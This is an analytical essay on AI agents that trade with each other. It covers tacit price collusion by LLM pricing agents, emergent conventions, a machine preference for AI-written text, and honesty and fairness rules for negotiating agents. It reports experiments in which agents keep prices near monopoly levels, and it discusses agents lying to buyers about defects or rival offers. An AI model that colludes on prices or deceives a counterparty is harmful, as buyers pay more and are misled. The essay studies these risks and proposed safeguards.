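Ana and Ben can authorise every deal their agents make and still have no say in what a second-hand bicycle usually costs. Baronchelli, who studies how conventions form, argues from this that everyone's agents work within terms that nobody authorised. A deal within an agent's mandate binds its principal. But when thousands of agents deal with one another, they settle on usual prices, usual conditions of sale and a shared sense of which offers deserve a reply. These terms then limit what anyone's agent can get, and a principal who authorises one bargain hasn't authorised the terms that prevail across all of them.

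The claim that agents will settle on shared terms is partly a prediction. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect a vast economy of trading agents to emerge without anyone planning it, but so far most of the evidence comes from experiments. The claim that nobody authorised the terms follows from Hobbes's rule that people are responsible only for what they commissioned a representative to do, though this is less clear for prices. A shop owner who tells her agent to maximise profit has authorised the high price it posts, but she hasn't authorised the shop across the street to keep its price high too.

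### How two sellers keep prices high without talking

Suppose two shops sell the same lock to a total of 100 buyers a week, and each lock costs them $10. Each shop has an agent that sets its price, and the agents can't communicate. At $20, each shop sells 50 locks and makes $500 a week. If one agent cuts its price to $18, its shop gets all 100 buyers and makes $800 a week until the other agent matches the cut. Then each shop makes $400 a week. After this happens a few times, each agent has learned that the other will match a cut, so both stay at $20. If they competed, the price would fall towards $10.

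A price cut is less profitable the faster the other agent reacts. The agent that cuts its price first gains $300 for each week before the other reacts, then loses $100 for each week that the low price lasts. If the other takes a week to react, the cut pays off unless the low price then lasts more than three weeks. If it reacts within an hour, the gain is less than $2 and disappears about three hours later.

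In 2020 the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello showed that simple programs can learn this pattern by trial and error. The programs couldn't communicate, yet they settled on prices well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. But the programs had to train for so long that it was doubtful real shops would use them.

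### Language models as sellers

Language models need no such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in a simulated market. Each agent received past prices and its own sales, and kept notes for itself. Each was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. Competing sellers in this market would charge $1.47, and a monopolist who owned both firms would charge $1.92.

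Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions, each in 21 runs of 300 rounds. One version ended by telling the agent not to "undermine profitability". The other mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Agents with the second version charged $1.69 on average in the last 50 rounds, while agents with the first charged substantially more, sometimes above the monopoly price. Both kinds of agent had the information that lower prices sell more, since they always gave that answer when asked. A shop owner choosing between the two versions would be unlikely to foresee how much the wording affects prices.

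In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2, using the first version. The average price was $1.79, and profits were 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

The agents' notes partly support the explanation in the lock example. When the researchers inserted a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent raised its price by about 4 cents on average. But the agents retaliated only mildly. With the first version of the instructions, a 10-cent cut by one agent was followed by a cut of only about 1 cent by the other in the next round. The second cut would grow to about 2 cents if the first one lasted. Two patient sellers who expected this response would settle at about $1.56 in this market, well below what these agents charged. Fear of a price war, or a reluctance to experiment, probably did more than retaliation to keep prices high.

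In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran a similar market with four sellers, using low-cost models from four companies. Each combination of models played 20 times, for 200 rounds each time. The competitive price was $1.33 and the monopoly price was $2.05. In the table, profit is 0% at the competitive price and 100% at the monopoly price, while buyers' benefit is 100% at the competitive price and 0% at the monopoly price.

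| Models running the four sellers | Average price | Sellers' extra profit | Buyers' benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini only | $2.29 | 72% | −19% |
| Claude only | $1.91 | 79% | 21% |
| DeepSeek only | $1.51 | 24% | 76% |
| GPT only | $2.62 | −15% | −11% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | $2.08 | 92% | −1% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | $1.82 | 73% | 32% |
| One of each | $1.41 | 2% | 94% |

The GPT sellers never settled on a price. Their prices mostly drifted above the monopoly level, which hurt buyers without helping the sellers. Mixing models didn't reliably restore competition. Only the market with one seller of each kind was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

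Lee's results also complicate the lock example. Gemini agents opened at $3.00 in all 220 cases, and Claude agents opened at $2.50 in all 220 of theirs. In four of the 20 Gemini-only markets, the price stayed at $3.00, although each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned by competing. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini agents responded to a rival's new price cut by cutting their own price only 22% of the time, and Claude agents did so 18% of the time. A high opening price and an early end to experimenting therefore seem to explain these markets better than the threat of retaliation does. Buyers pay the same either way, but a regulator would find even less that looks like an agreement.

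Some evidence comes from real markets too. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations in which profit margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

### A preference that no single agent shows

Agents can also settle on conventions that have nothing to do with prices. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances*, 2025), co-written by Baronchelli, agents met in pairs, each picked a name from a list, and both earned a reward if the names matched. Nobody told them which name to use, and no agent could see the whole group, yet the group settled on a single name.

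Baronchelli emphasises that a group could come to strongly favour one name even though its members showed no such preference when tested one at a time. In one set of tests, groups choosing between Q and M settled on M in all 40 runs, but groups choosing between F and J settled on F in only 24 of 40, which could easily be chance.

Such a preference could arise if agents are slightly more likely to abandon one option than the other after a mismatch. Suppose half the agents start with M and half with Q. After a mismatch, an agent that chose Q switches to M 60% of the time, while one that chose M switches to Q 50% of the time. Each mismatch then adds an average of 0.1 agents to the M side, so M will probably take over. Baronchelli says one could inspect every agent and miss the group's preference. Inspecting only first choices would miss this one, but testing how agents behave after a mismatch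 would reveal it.

Trading agents might similarly settle on a standard deposit or payment deadline. The naming game is limited evidence for this, because its players don't care which name wins, whereas buyers and sellers want different terms. The study also found that a committed minority of agents could overturn a convention, so a company that runs many agents might be able to push the standard terms in its favour.

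### Offers that machines prefer

Shared preferences among agents can also affect whose offers succeed. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five language models wrote their own descriptions of the same items, then chose between the human and machine versions, seeing each pair in both orders.

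| Items described by GPT-4 or a person | Models chose GPT-4's version | People chose GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

Only 13 people did the human ratings, so those figures are rough. But poor human writing is unlikely to explain the gap for products. In *Reply to Yu et al.*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) point out that online sellers often hire professionals to write their descriptions.

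Models don't seem to favour their own writing in particular. Žatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 of these choices. Models picked their own text about 2 percentage points more often than expected, which could be chance. A preference of 4 points or more would probably have shown up in the data. A seller who writes her own advertisement therefore can't avoid the problem by looking for buyers whose agents use a different model. The models studied are now old, though, and newer ones may choose differently.

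Laurito and colleagues call the cost of AI writing help a "gate tax" on people who want AI systems to give their writing full consideration. Ana would hardly notice it, since a free chatbot can rewrite her bicycle advertisement in seconds. The burden is heavier for someone who can't use a chatbot, or who wants to apply for a job in her own words.

### Why customs among agents may be different

People have always lived with customs that nobody chose, such as how much value a bicycle loses in its first year, or whether shoppers in a country haggle or pay the marked price. In a competitive market, no single person sets the price, which protects buyers because nobody can rig it. So terms can't be wrong just because nobody chose them. Baronchelli's argument also needs the premise that agents' terms are more harmful than human customs, or harder to correct.

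Speed gives this premise some support. Quick responses make price cuts less profitable and leave less time to notice a mistake. In 2011 two Amazon booksellers used programs to price a biology book, *The Making of a Fly*. One program set its price at 0.998 times the other's, while the other set its price at 1.27 times the first's. Each rule was harmless alone, but together they raised the price by about 27% with every round of updates, until one copy cost $23,698,655.93. Nobody had to buy the book at that price, but in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 real trades went through as US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The programs in both cases were simpler than a language model, which might identify $23 million as too much for a textbook.

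Baronchelli adds that speed is more dangerous when everyone reacts alike, and cites *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which found that different models give similar answers to open-ended questions. In its main example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. The study reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, tried a similar prompt on 15 newer models. About 81% of the answers mentioned a river, but the rest included many other images, and time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested. They also object that the original study compared answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions, which are bound to differ more. Even when two answers to the same question expressed different ideas, they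 counted as similar 20–32% of the time. The original study's pairs counted as similar two to three times as often, so this doesn't explain all of the similarity. Neither study can show that models are more alike than people are, because neither measured how similar people's answers would be.

Lee's opening prices are better evidence about markets. For two of the four models, agents built on the same model always opened at the same price, but the four models behaved very differently. The danger therefore seems greatest where many sellers use the same model.

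It therefore matters how many companies supply the agents. If most shops in a town rent their agents from one company, an update to its model could raise all their prices overnight, without any shop changing its instructions. But concentration also weakens the claim that nobody is responsible for the terms. The company may not have chosen the higher prices, but it can measure what its agents do across all its customers and change their behaviour, which nobody can do for a custom among thousands of independent traders.

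### Who is harmed and whom they can ask

Buyers bear most of the cost of high prices, usually in amounts too small for any of them to pursue. A buyer's own agent may not help if every seller's agent holds out for the same price, and it might even create new ways for the buyer to lose. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research by Affonso in which platforms and sellers separately learn to exploit the biases of shopping agents, which harms consumers even though the platforms and sellers have no agreement. People without an agent also pay the higher prices, and machines may also pass over what these people write.

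Suppose a customer learns that she paid $20 for a lock that would have cost $12 if the shops had competed. She chose to buy it and nobody lied to her, so the sale stands. She could complain to a competition authority, but antitrust law generally requires an agreement between the sellers, and these sellers had none. It also isn't clear that either shopkeeper did anything wrong. Fish and colleagues show that a cautious merchant who asked ChatGPT whether using it would lead to collusion could receive a firm no. Daniel Glad, an official at the US Justice Department, warned in May 2026 that "the model did it" is no substitute for complying with the law, but a shop could understand its pricing software perfectly and still find no agreement to report.

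If the law no longer required an agreement, regulators would still have to decide whom to pursue. In Lee's markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini agents kept the price up, while the DeepSeek agents charged about six cents less and made more money. A rule against leading prices upwards would therefore apply to the Gemini agents, even though they gained less, and a rule based on profit would apply to the DeepSeek agents, even though they charged less.

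A seller who writes her own advertisement and loses a sale to a machine-written one has an even weaker legal claim. She will probably never find out why she lost the sale, and discrimination law doesn't treat people who write their own advertisements as a protected group. She might have a case if the preference for machine-written advertisements mainly excluded a group that is protected, such as disabled people who can't use AI writing tools.

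Baronchelli asks whether people harmed by the combined behaviour of many agents can reach someone with the authority to put it right. *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), an interview with the philosopher Christian List, raises the related difficulty that laws deal with individuals and organisations, while a swarm of agents is not clearly either. The customer who overpaid for her lock could write to the company that supplies the shops' agents, or to the marketplace if she bought it online. Either might be able to detect and change the pattern, but neither generally has a duty to do so at her request.

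## Building ethical norms into the rules of interaction

If agents can settle on harmful terms that nobody chose, people may want to set some terms in advance. A developer can train an agent to follow a norm, a marketplace can make the norm profitable to follow or use software to check compliance, and an institution can punish those who break it. "Make no false claim to the other side" is a good norm to start with, because nearly everyone accepts it and it is simpler than fairness.

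### What counts as a false claim

While selling the bicycle to Ben, Ana's agent could tell him that the frame is sound when it has a crack, invent another buyer who has offered $65, or say that Ana can't accept less than $60 when her limit is $40. The agent can keep her limit private without making a false claim, and it has a duty to her to do so.

Human negotiators often treat bluffs about limits differently from other lies. The American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct* forbid lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to a third person, but the official comment adds that negotiators don't ordinarily take statements about an acceptable settlement as statements of fact. A lawyer can therefore usually bluff about her client's limit, but she can't invent a rival offer. This convention does little harm between lawyers, who all know it, but Ben may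 not know it and might believe the agent's bluff.

### Honesty as part of the agent's character

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the character and values the company wants its model to have. It covers "non-principals", the people and agents Claude deals with but doesn't act for, such as the other side in a negotiation. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards them without representing their interests. Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone", even with a white lie, but it may withhold information. An agent that followed this would refuse to invent a buyer and could decline to discuss its client's limit.

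Anthropic makes an exception for "performative assertions", statements that both sides know don't express the speaker's own view, such as a persuasive essay a user requested. The exception might cover a bluff between two agents that both know the lawyers' convention. It wouldn't cover a bluff that Ben believes, and only a bluff he believes would make him pay more.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) told models not to mislead users, developers or third parties unless someone with authority explicitly instructed them to. An agent told only to get the best price could not invent a buyer. Ana could order it to invent one, though OpenAI's separate usage policies might forbid that. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that requiring an explicit instruction keeps any departure from the truth transparent, but it is transparent only to Ana, because Ben never sees her instructions.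 The requirement could still prevent many lies. Köbis and colleagues found that people cheat far more readily when they can set a vague goal than when they must spell out the lie.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. The company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists care among the new values and says it includes attending to the circumstances of people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. An instruction to follow professional norms doesn't settle whether an agent may bluff, because lawyers accept bluffs about bargaining limits that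 many private sellers would call lies.

Anthropic seems to find the question hard too. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Anthropic has been asking law firms how lawyers push a client's case while keeping the result reasonable. The company is also considering how to make an agent suspicious enough of other agents without making it "paranoid".

A principal may lose little when their agent treats the other side decently. In Project Swap, Anthropic told half the agents to be ruthless and the other half to make sure that everyone else got a book they liked too. According to Colliander, the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, a sixth of the gain from upgrading the cheapest model to the strongest. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between agents and found that warm agents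 consistently did better than cold ones. Neither result measures how much a principal loses when their agent is honest, because a warm agent can still lie. The people in Project Swap were also colleagues swapping books, so a ruthless agent had little to gain.

Training is the only safeguard that can work in private conversations and on claims no outsider can check, such as Ana's limit. It doesn't help if Ana tells her agent that the cracked frame is sound, because the agent will repeat this in good faith. Ana could also ask the model to draft a message about an invented buyer, then send it herself. Anthropic's honesty principles cover only what Claude asserts on its own behalf, so the model would have to weigh the harm to decide whether to help. If it refused, she could use a model with weaker safeguards, and Ben couldn't tell which model she was using.

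Models also fall short of their developers' rules. OpenAI gives several reasons: training can lag behind the rules or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, it can't cover every situation, and a model may learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons.

### Imagining that everyone did the same

Researchers have tried to strengthen such norms by prompting agents to universalise, or judge an act by what would happen if everyone did it. Giorgio Piatti and colleagues tested this in 2024 with GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource such as a lake. The lake holds up to 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever the agents leave each month doubles, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tonnes, the lake refills every month. If each takes 15, the remaining 25 tonnes grow only to 50, and the same catch would empty the lake the next month.

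In a simulation where AI agents fished from a shared lake, most models overfished until the lake was empty, and even the best one avoided this in fewer than 54% of runs. When the agents were told that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, they made the fish last significantly longer.

The sentence gave the agents a number as well as a moral idea, so they may have benefited mainly from the arithmetic. Restraint also protected each agent's own future catch, whereas an agent could gain by lying to Ben even if it understood what would happen if everyone lied. If every seller invented rival buyers, nobody would believe in them and the lie would stop working, but one more lie hardly affects buyers' trust. The models are also old, and newer ones may manage the lake without help.

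### An auction that rewards honest bids

A market's rules can ensure that bidders gain nothing by lying about what they would pay. In a second-price auction, each bidder privately enters a price, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose Ana auctions her bicycle, and Ben would pay up to $70, Dana $62 and Eli $55. If all three bid honestly, Ben wins and pays $62, which is $8 less than he was willing to pay.

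Ben can't do better with any other bid. If he bids $65 or $80, he still pays $62. If he bids $60, Dana wins and he loses his $8 gain. And if he had bid $80 and Dana had bid $75, he would have paid $75 for something worth $70 to him. Whatever the others bid, an honest bid does at least as well for him as any other. Economists call a rule like this incentive-compatible because honest bidding serves Ben's interests, so his agent doesn't need ethical principles to bid honestly.

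The auction doesn't make Ana honest about her own limit. If she sets a minimum of $65, Ben pays $65 instead of $62, though she risks losing the sale if nobody values the bicycle that highly. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no rule can make both sides of a bargain honest and still complete every worthwhile trade without outside money.

The auction also doesn't require Ana to disclose the crack. Bidders honestly report what they would pay for the bicycle as advertised, which may differ from the bicycle she is actually selling.

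Dishonest participants can also manipulate the price:

- Ana could bid $69 under a false name, so that Ben pays $69.
- Ben could pay Dana $3 to stay out, which cuts the price to $55 and leaves him $4 better off.
- A dishonest auctioneer who has seen Ben's bid could invent another just below it.

Verified identities would make false names harder to use, but side payments would still be hard to detect.

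Auctions also favour people with more money. *Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev and colleagues, draws on an idea of Ronald Dworkin's and suggests giving each person's agent the same starting budget in a special currency. If neighbours bid for charging points with 100 tokens each, a rich neighbour can't win every evening. This works only if nobody can buy tokens for cash. A poor neighbour might be glad to sell hers, so the organisers would have to prevent such sales even when both sides want them.

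### Signed mandates

Software can also check that a message comes from Ana's agent and that Ana authorised the sale. Both checks use digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, released in September 2025, uses signed records that it also calls mandates. One holds the user's instructions and limits, such as a maximum price. Another lists the exact items and the total, and a third shows the bank that an agent took part. If the user is away, her signed instructions replace her final approval.

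In 2025, OpenAI described a similar record that lists the tools an agent may use, the most it may spend and when it must stop. Any agents that agent brings in must keep to the same limits. According to Colliander, Anthropic has explored having users sign a document that confirms the agent's mandate and the rules it must follow, much like a power of attorney.

In bargaining, unlike ordinary shopping, the mandate contains Ana's floor, which has to stay secret from Ben. A marketplace could check prices against the floor without revealing it, but it should check only a price that both agents have already accepted. Otherwise, Ben's agent could propose $60, $55, $50 and $45 and learn roughly where the floor is from the first rejection.

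A signature doesn't make a statement true. Ana can sign a description that leaves out the crack, though Ben could later use the signature to prove that the description was hers. Someone who steals her key can sign as her. A company could also get users to sign mandates so broad that they cover almost any purchase.

### Rules for admitting agents

Signed identities help only if websites admit agents that show them. Pattison and colleagues propose three principles for admitting agents: delegation, transparency and proportional restriction. Under the delegation principle, anyone entitled to use a service may use it through an authenticated agent, much as they may choose their own browser. Pattison and colleagues accept that a website may stop a subscriber from lending her account to a friend, because the friend might otherwise have paid for one, but they argue that an agent takes no such benefit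 for itself. The company behind the agent may still benefit, for example through commissions. Pattison and colleagues rule out some of these benefits by requiring agents to stay within what the user authorised, so an agent could not collect training data for its developer.

The transparency principle applies to both agents and platforms. Pattison and colleagues would let agents identify themselves by building on existing standards such as OAuth 2.0. That standard lets a person give an app limited access to an account without sharing a password. Where people can visit a page anonymously, an agent could prove that someone has authorised it without revealing who.

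Openness alone would make honest agents easier to block, so the principle of proportional restriction allows a platform to restrict agents only to prevent a concrete harm. The restriction must help prevent that harm and be the mildest one that would work, and its drawbacks must not outweigh its benefits. A platform can restrict agents to prevent fraud, limit server load or protect other people's privacy, but not to shield its own agent from competition. Pattison and colleagues doubt that lost advertising revenue can justify restrictions, since people are already allowed to use ad blockers.

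In Amazon's dispute with Meta over stored login details, for example, Amazon might have to require limited access tokens before it could block Muse. If one company's agents repeatedly lied to sellers, a marketplace could exclude those agents but not everyone else's. Agents also impose real costs on platforms, some of which told Pattison and colleagues that an agent handling a single request can create 20 times as much traffic as a person. Under the proportionality test, a platform would probably have to try limits or fees before banning agents.

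A platform could still describe a commercial motive as a security concern, so outsiders need to be able to examine its reasons. Pattison and colleagues suggest that the FTC could treat secret blocking as deceptive if a platform implies that access is unrestricted and the blocking matters to customers. They consider legislation the better way to require common credentials and disclosure, because courts have recently struck down major FTC rules.

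### Records, penalties and appeals

Ben will probably discover the crack only after he has paid. To discourage the lie, a marketplace could hold a deposit from Ana and keep it if Ben proves that her description was false. Suppose hiding the crack adds $20 to the price, and buyers can prove such lies in one case out of four. If Ben proves it, Ana has to refund the $20 and loses her deposit. Her three-in-four chance of keeping $20 is worth $15 on average, so a one-in-four chance of losing the deposit outweighs it only if the deposit is more than $60. Honest sellers who can't spare $60 would be shut out. If an inspection service raised the rate of proof to one in two, a deposit of just over $20 would be enough.

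*Institutional AI* tests penalties for breaking a different norm, the ban on collusion. AI sellers chose how much to supply and could keep prices high by dividing the market between them. Some groups had no rules, and others had a written ban in their instructions. For the rest, the researchers published a "governance graph", a file that lists the standings a seller can have, the evidence that changes a seller's standing, the penalties that follow and the way to regain good standing. Software applied the graph and kept a log that nobody could alter. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules and 5.6% of runs with the graph, while the written ban made no reliable difference.

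The extra sentence in GovSim worked and the ban on collusion failed, probably because limiting their catch benefited the agents themselves, while obeying the ban meant giving up profit. Lying to a buyer, like colluding, can raise a seller's profit, so a written rule against it may need penalties too.

In a simulated market, the researchers could work out what competition would have looked like, which regulators can't easily do in a real one. Publishing the thresholds also shows sellers how close to collusion they can go. To detect false claims, software could compare Ana's advertisement with an inspector's report, but that comparison would not easily settle whether "rides like new" is a lie.

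Automatic penalties can also punish people who made an honest mistake or did nothing wrong. Ana may have believed the previous owner, who told her that the frame was sound. Ben may have cracked it himself and blamed her to get a refund. Tomašev and colleagues propose layered oversight, in which automated systems monitor trades and human experts handle the difficult cases. Appeals would also have to be cheap. If an appeal cost as much as the $125 that Moffatt paid in tribunal fees, few people would contest the loss of a $60 deposit.

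### Agents that write their own laws

Agents could also make the rules themselves. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested this in a version of the GovSim fishery. Each of the five agents needed seven units of fish a round for 12 rounds, and any agent that ran out left the simulation permanently. The agents proposed laws as short computer programs that could limit catches, move savings or exile a member. Software tried each law on a copy of the simulation and showed the agents what it would do. The law took effect if a majority voted for it.

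When fish were plentiful, 75% of communities with lawmaking lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of those without it. The difference is only suggestive, because its p-value rises from 0.035 to 0.21 after correction for multiple comparisons. In the harshest version, the lake shrank until it could supply only 28 units a round for agents that needed 35, and lawmaking raised the success rate from zero to 2.5%.

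Exiling one agent would have cut the need to exactly 28 units. The agents often proposed exile but almost always voted it down when the preview named the agent to be exiled. Rehm then put one exile law to repeated votes in different forms. The law passed 8% of the time when the preview named an agent who would have to leave at once, and 55% of the time when the exile would happen only in a later crisis, so the preview named nobody. Showing voters the full program didn't close the gap.

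People usually think a general law is fairer than one aimed at a named person. Here, the general form made it easier to overlook the person the law would harm. Whoever designs the ballot therefore has a lot of influence over which laws pass, even if every agent has a vote. We also can't tell from the votes whether the agents' principals would accept the result. One model approved its own exile laws 85% of the time when they applied to another agent and 3% of the time when they applied to the agent that wrote them.

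In another version, the community started with a treasury of 100 units. The lake fell at most seven units short each round, so 84 units would have fed everyone to the end. Proposals for exile almost disappeared, and ten of the 40 communities kept all five members. Most of the others failed despite having enough to survive. Rehm used mostly small, cheap models, and stronger ones might have budgeted better.

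### Three ways to divide $100

A rule against lying about a cracked frame is fairly easy to apply, because the frame is either cracked or not. Fairness depends on more of the circumstances. Aristotle argued that general laws go wrong in cases lawmakers didn't foresee, and that a good judge has to correct them. Anthropic likewise says that strict rules can work badly in unexpected situations, though they make an AI model more predictable and easier to test. People also disagree about what a fairness rule should achieve, even in a very simple case.

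Suppose two agents have to divide $100 between their principals, and neither principal gets anything unless the agents agree. One principal has $1 million and the other has $10. The simplest rule gives each principal $50.

The Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, picks the split that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains in utility, or how much better off each one is. If utility were proportional to dollars, they would split $100 equally, since 50 × 50 is more than 60 × 40. But economists often assume that doubling a person's wealth is worth the same to them however much they have. A poor party who starts with $10 then gains ln(1 + x/10) from receiving x dollars, while a rich party's gain is almost exactly proportional to the remaining 100 − x dollars. The product is largest when x is about 34, so the poor party gets about $34 and the rich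 party about $66.

Moving one dollar from the poor party to the rich one, starting from an equal split, raises the rich party's gain by 2%. The poor party's gain falls by only about 0.9%, because most of her benefit came from her first few dollars, so the product of the two gains goes up. The method compares percentage changes in each party's own gain and doesn't account for how much more a dollar matters to her. Nash left this out on purpose, since his theory doesn't assume that one person's benefit can be compared with another's. His solution may well predict how such a negotiation would end, because someone desperate for a little money will settle for less, but using it as a standard of fairness means giving her less because she needs the money more.

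A needs-based rule could cover urgent needs first and divide the rest equally. If the poor party needs $80 to keep her electricity on, she gets $90 and the rich party gets $10.

| Rule | Poor party | Rich party | Information required | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | $50 | $50 | The sum to be divided | Hide part of the sum |
| Nash solution, with gains in utility | $34 | $66 | What money is worth to each party, and what each gets without a deal | Pretend not to need the money |
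| Urgent needs first, then equal division | $90 | $10 | Each party's urgent needs | Exaggerate the needs |

A seemingly neutral ban on false claims can favour one side, depending on which of these rules it accompanies. Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian showed in 1979 that when two people divide a sum by Nash's method, each does best by claiming that every extra dollar is worth the same to them. If the poor party's agent made this false claim, she would get $50, which is $16 more than she gets by telling the truth. The rich party loses nothing by being honest. Under the needs-based rule, the ban protects the rich party from invented electricity bills.

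Each of the three rules fits in a line of code, so a norm like fairness can, in a sense, be written as a rule. But people still have to judge which rule to use and what counts as an urgent need. They may also think all three leave out something important, such as who did the work that earned the $100.

### Who may choose the rule

If a marketplace settled a million such cases a year, switching from equal division to the needs-based rule would move $40 million from rich to poor, while switching to the Nash solution would move $16 million from poor to rich. No test of an agent's ability can show which rule is right. OpenAI accepts that intelligence alone doesn't settle ethical trade-offs, and gives this as a reason for publishing rules that people can debate.

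The rule also has to bind both sides. If the rich party's agent gave away $40 on its own initiative, it would breach its duty of loyalty. Developers therefore can't make divisions fair just by training each agent to be generous.

Some economists would keep redistribution out of individual deals. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in 1994 that governments can redistribute income more efficiently through taxes than through legal rules. Under the needs-based rule, for example, a rich person would get $10 from dealing with someone in urgent need and $50 from dealing with another rich person, so he would avoid people in need. This is a strong objection to the needs-based rule in an open market. But it doesn't support the Nash solution, and governments may never pass the taxes that would make up for unequal deals. Equal division seems the best default when neither side has a special claim to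 the money, and it doesn't require anyone to reveal how poor they are.

Developers already make some of these choices. Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, points out that Claude's constitution makes Anthropic's decision-making processes the final authority, followed by the businesses that use Claude and then their users. The other side in a negotiation has no place in this order. At OpenAI, any employee can propose changes to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve them. The public can give feedback but has no vote. A company may reasonably decide that its product won't lie, just as a law firm may turn away dishonest clients. But it has a much weaker claim to decide how strangers divide their money, especially if only a few companies supply most of the agents.

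A marketplace can publish a rule and let people who dislike it go elsewhere, but this is fair only if they have another marketplace to use. The two parties could instead choose the rule themselves, but the rich one would want the Nash solution and the poor one the needs-based rule, so they would be bargaining over the same money again. They would find it easier to agree before either knew who would be in need, as members of a cooperative might when they adopt a rule for all their future trades.

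Professional bodies could help with questions that call for expertise. Colliander reports that Anthropic compares agents with American stockbrokers, who must look for the best available price. Human brokers and advisers also have to pass licensing exams, and agents might need a similar certificate and a test of whether they have understood their client. A professional body could also decide when agents may bluff, as the bar association did for lawyers. But it would need members who represent people like Ben, because negotiators alone would probably write bluffing rules that suit themselves.

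Legislatures have the best claim to decide who gets the money, because rich and poor can both vote them in or out. They already set minimum wages and cap interest rates. But they are slow, and online markets cross borders. Legislatures could sensibly ban false claims, set any minimum share and guarantee an appeal to someone outside the marketplace. Within those limits, each marketplace could choose its own rule for dividing gains, as long as it published the rule so that Ben could read it before sending his agent to bargain.
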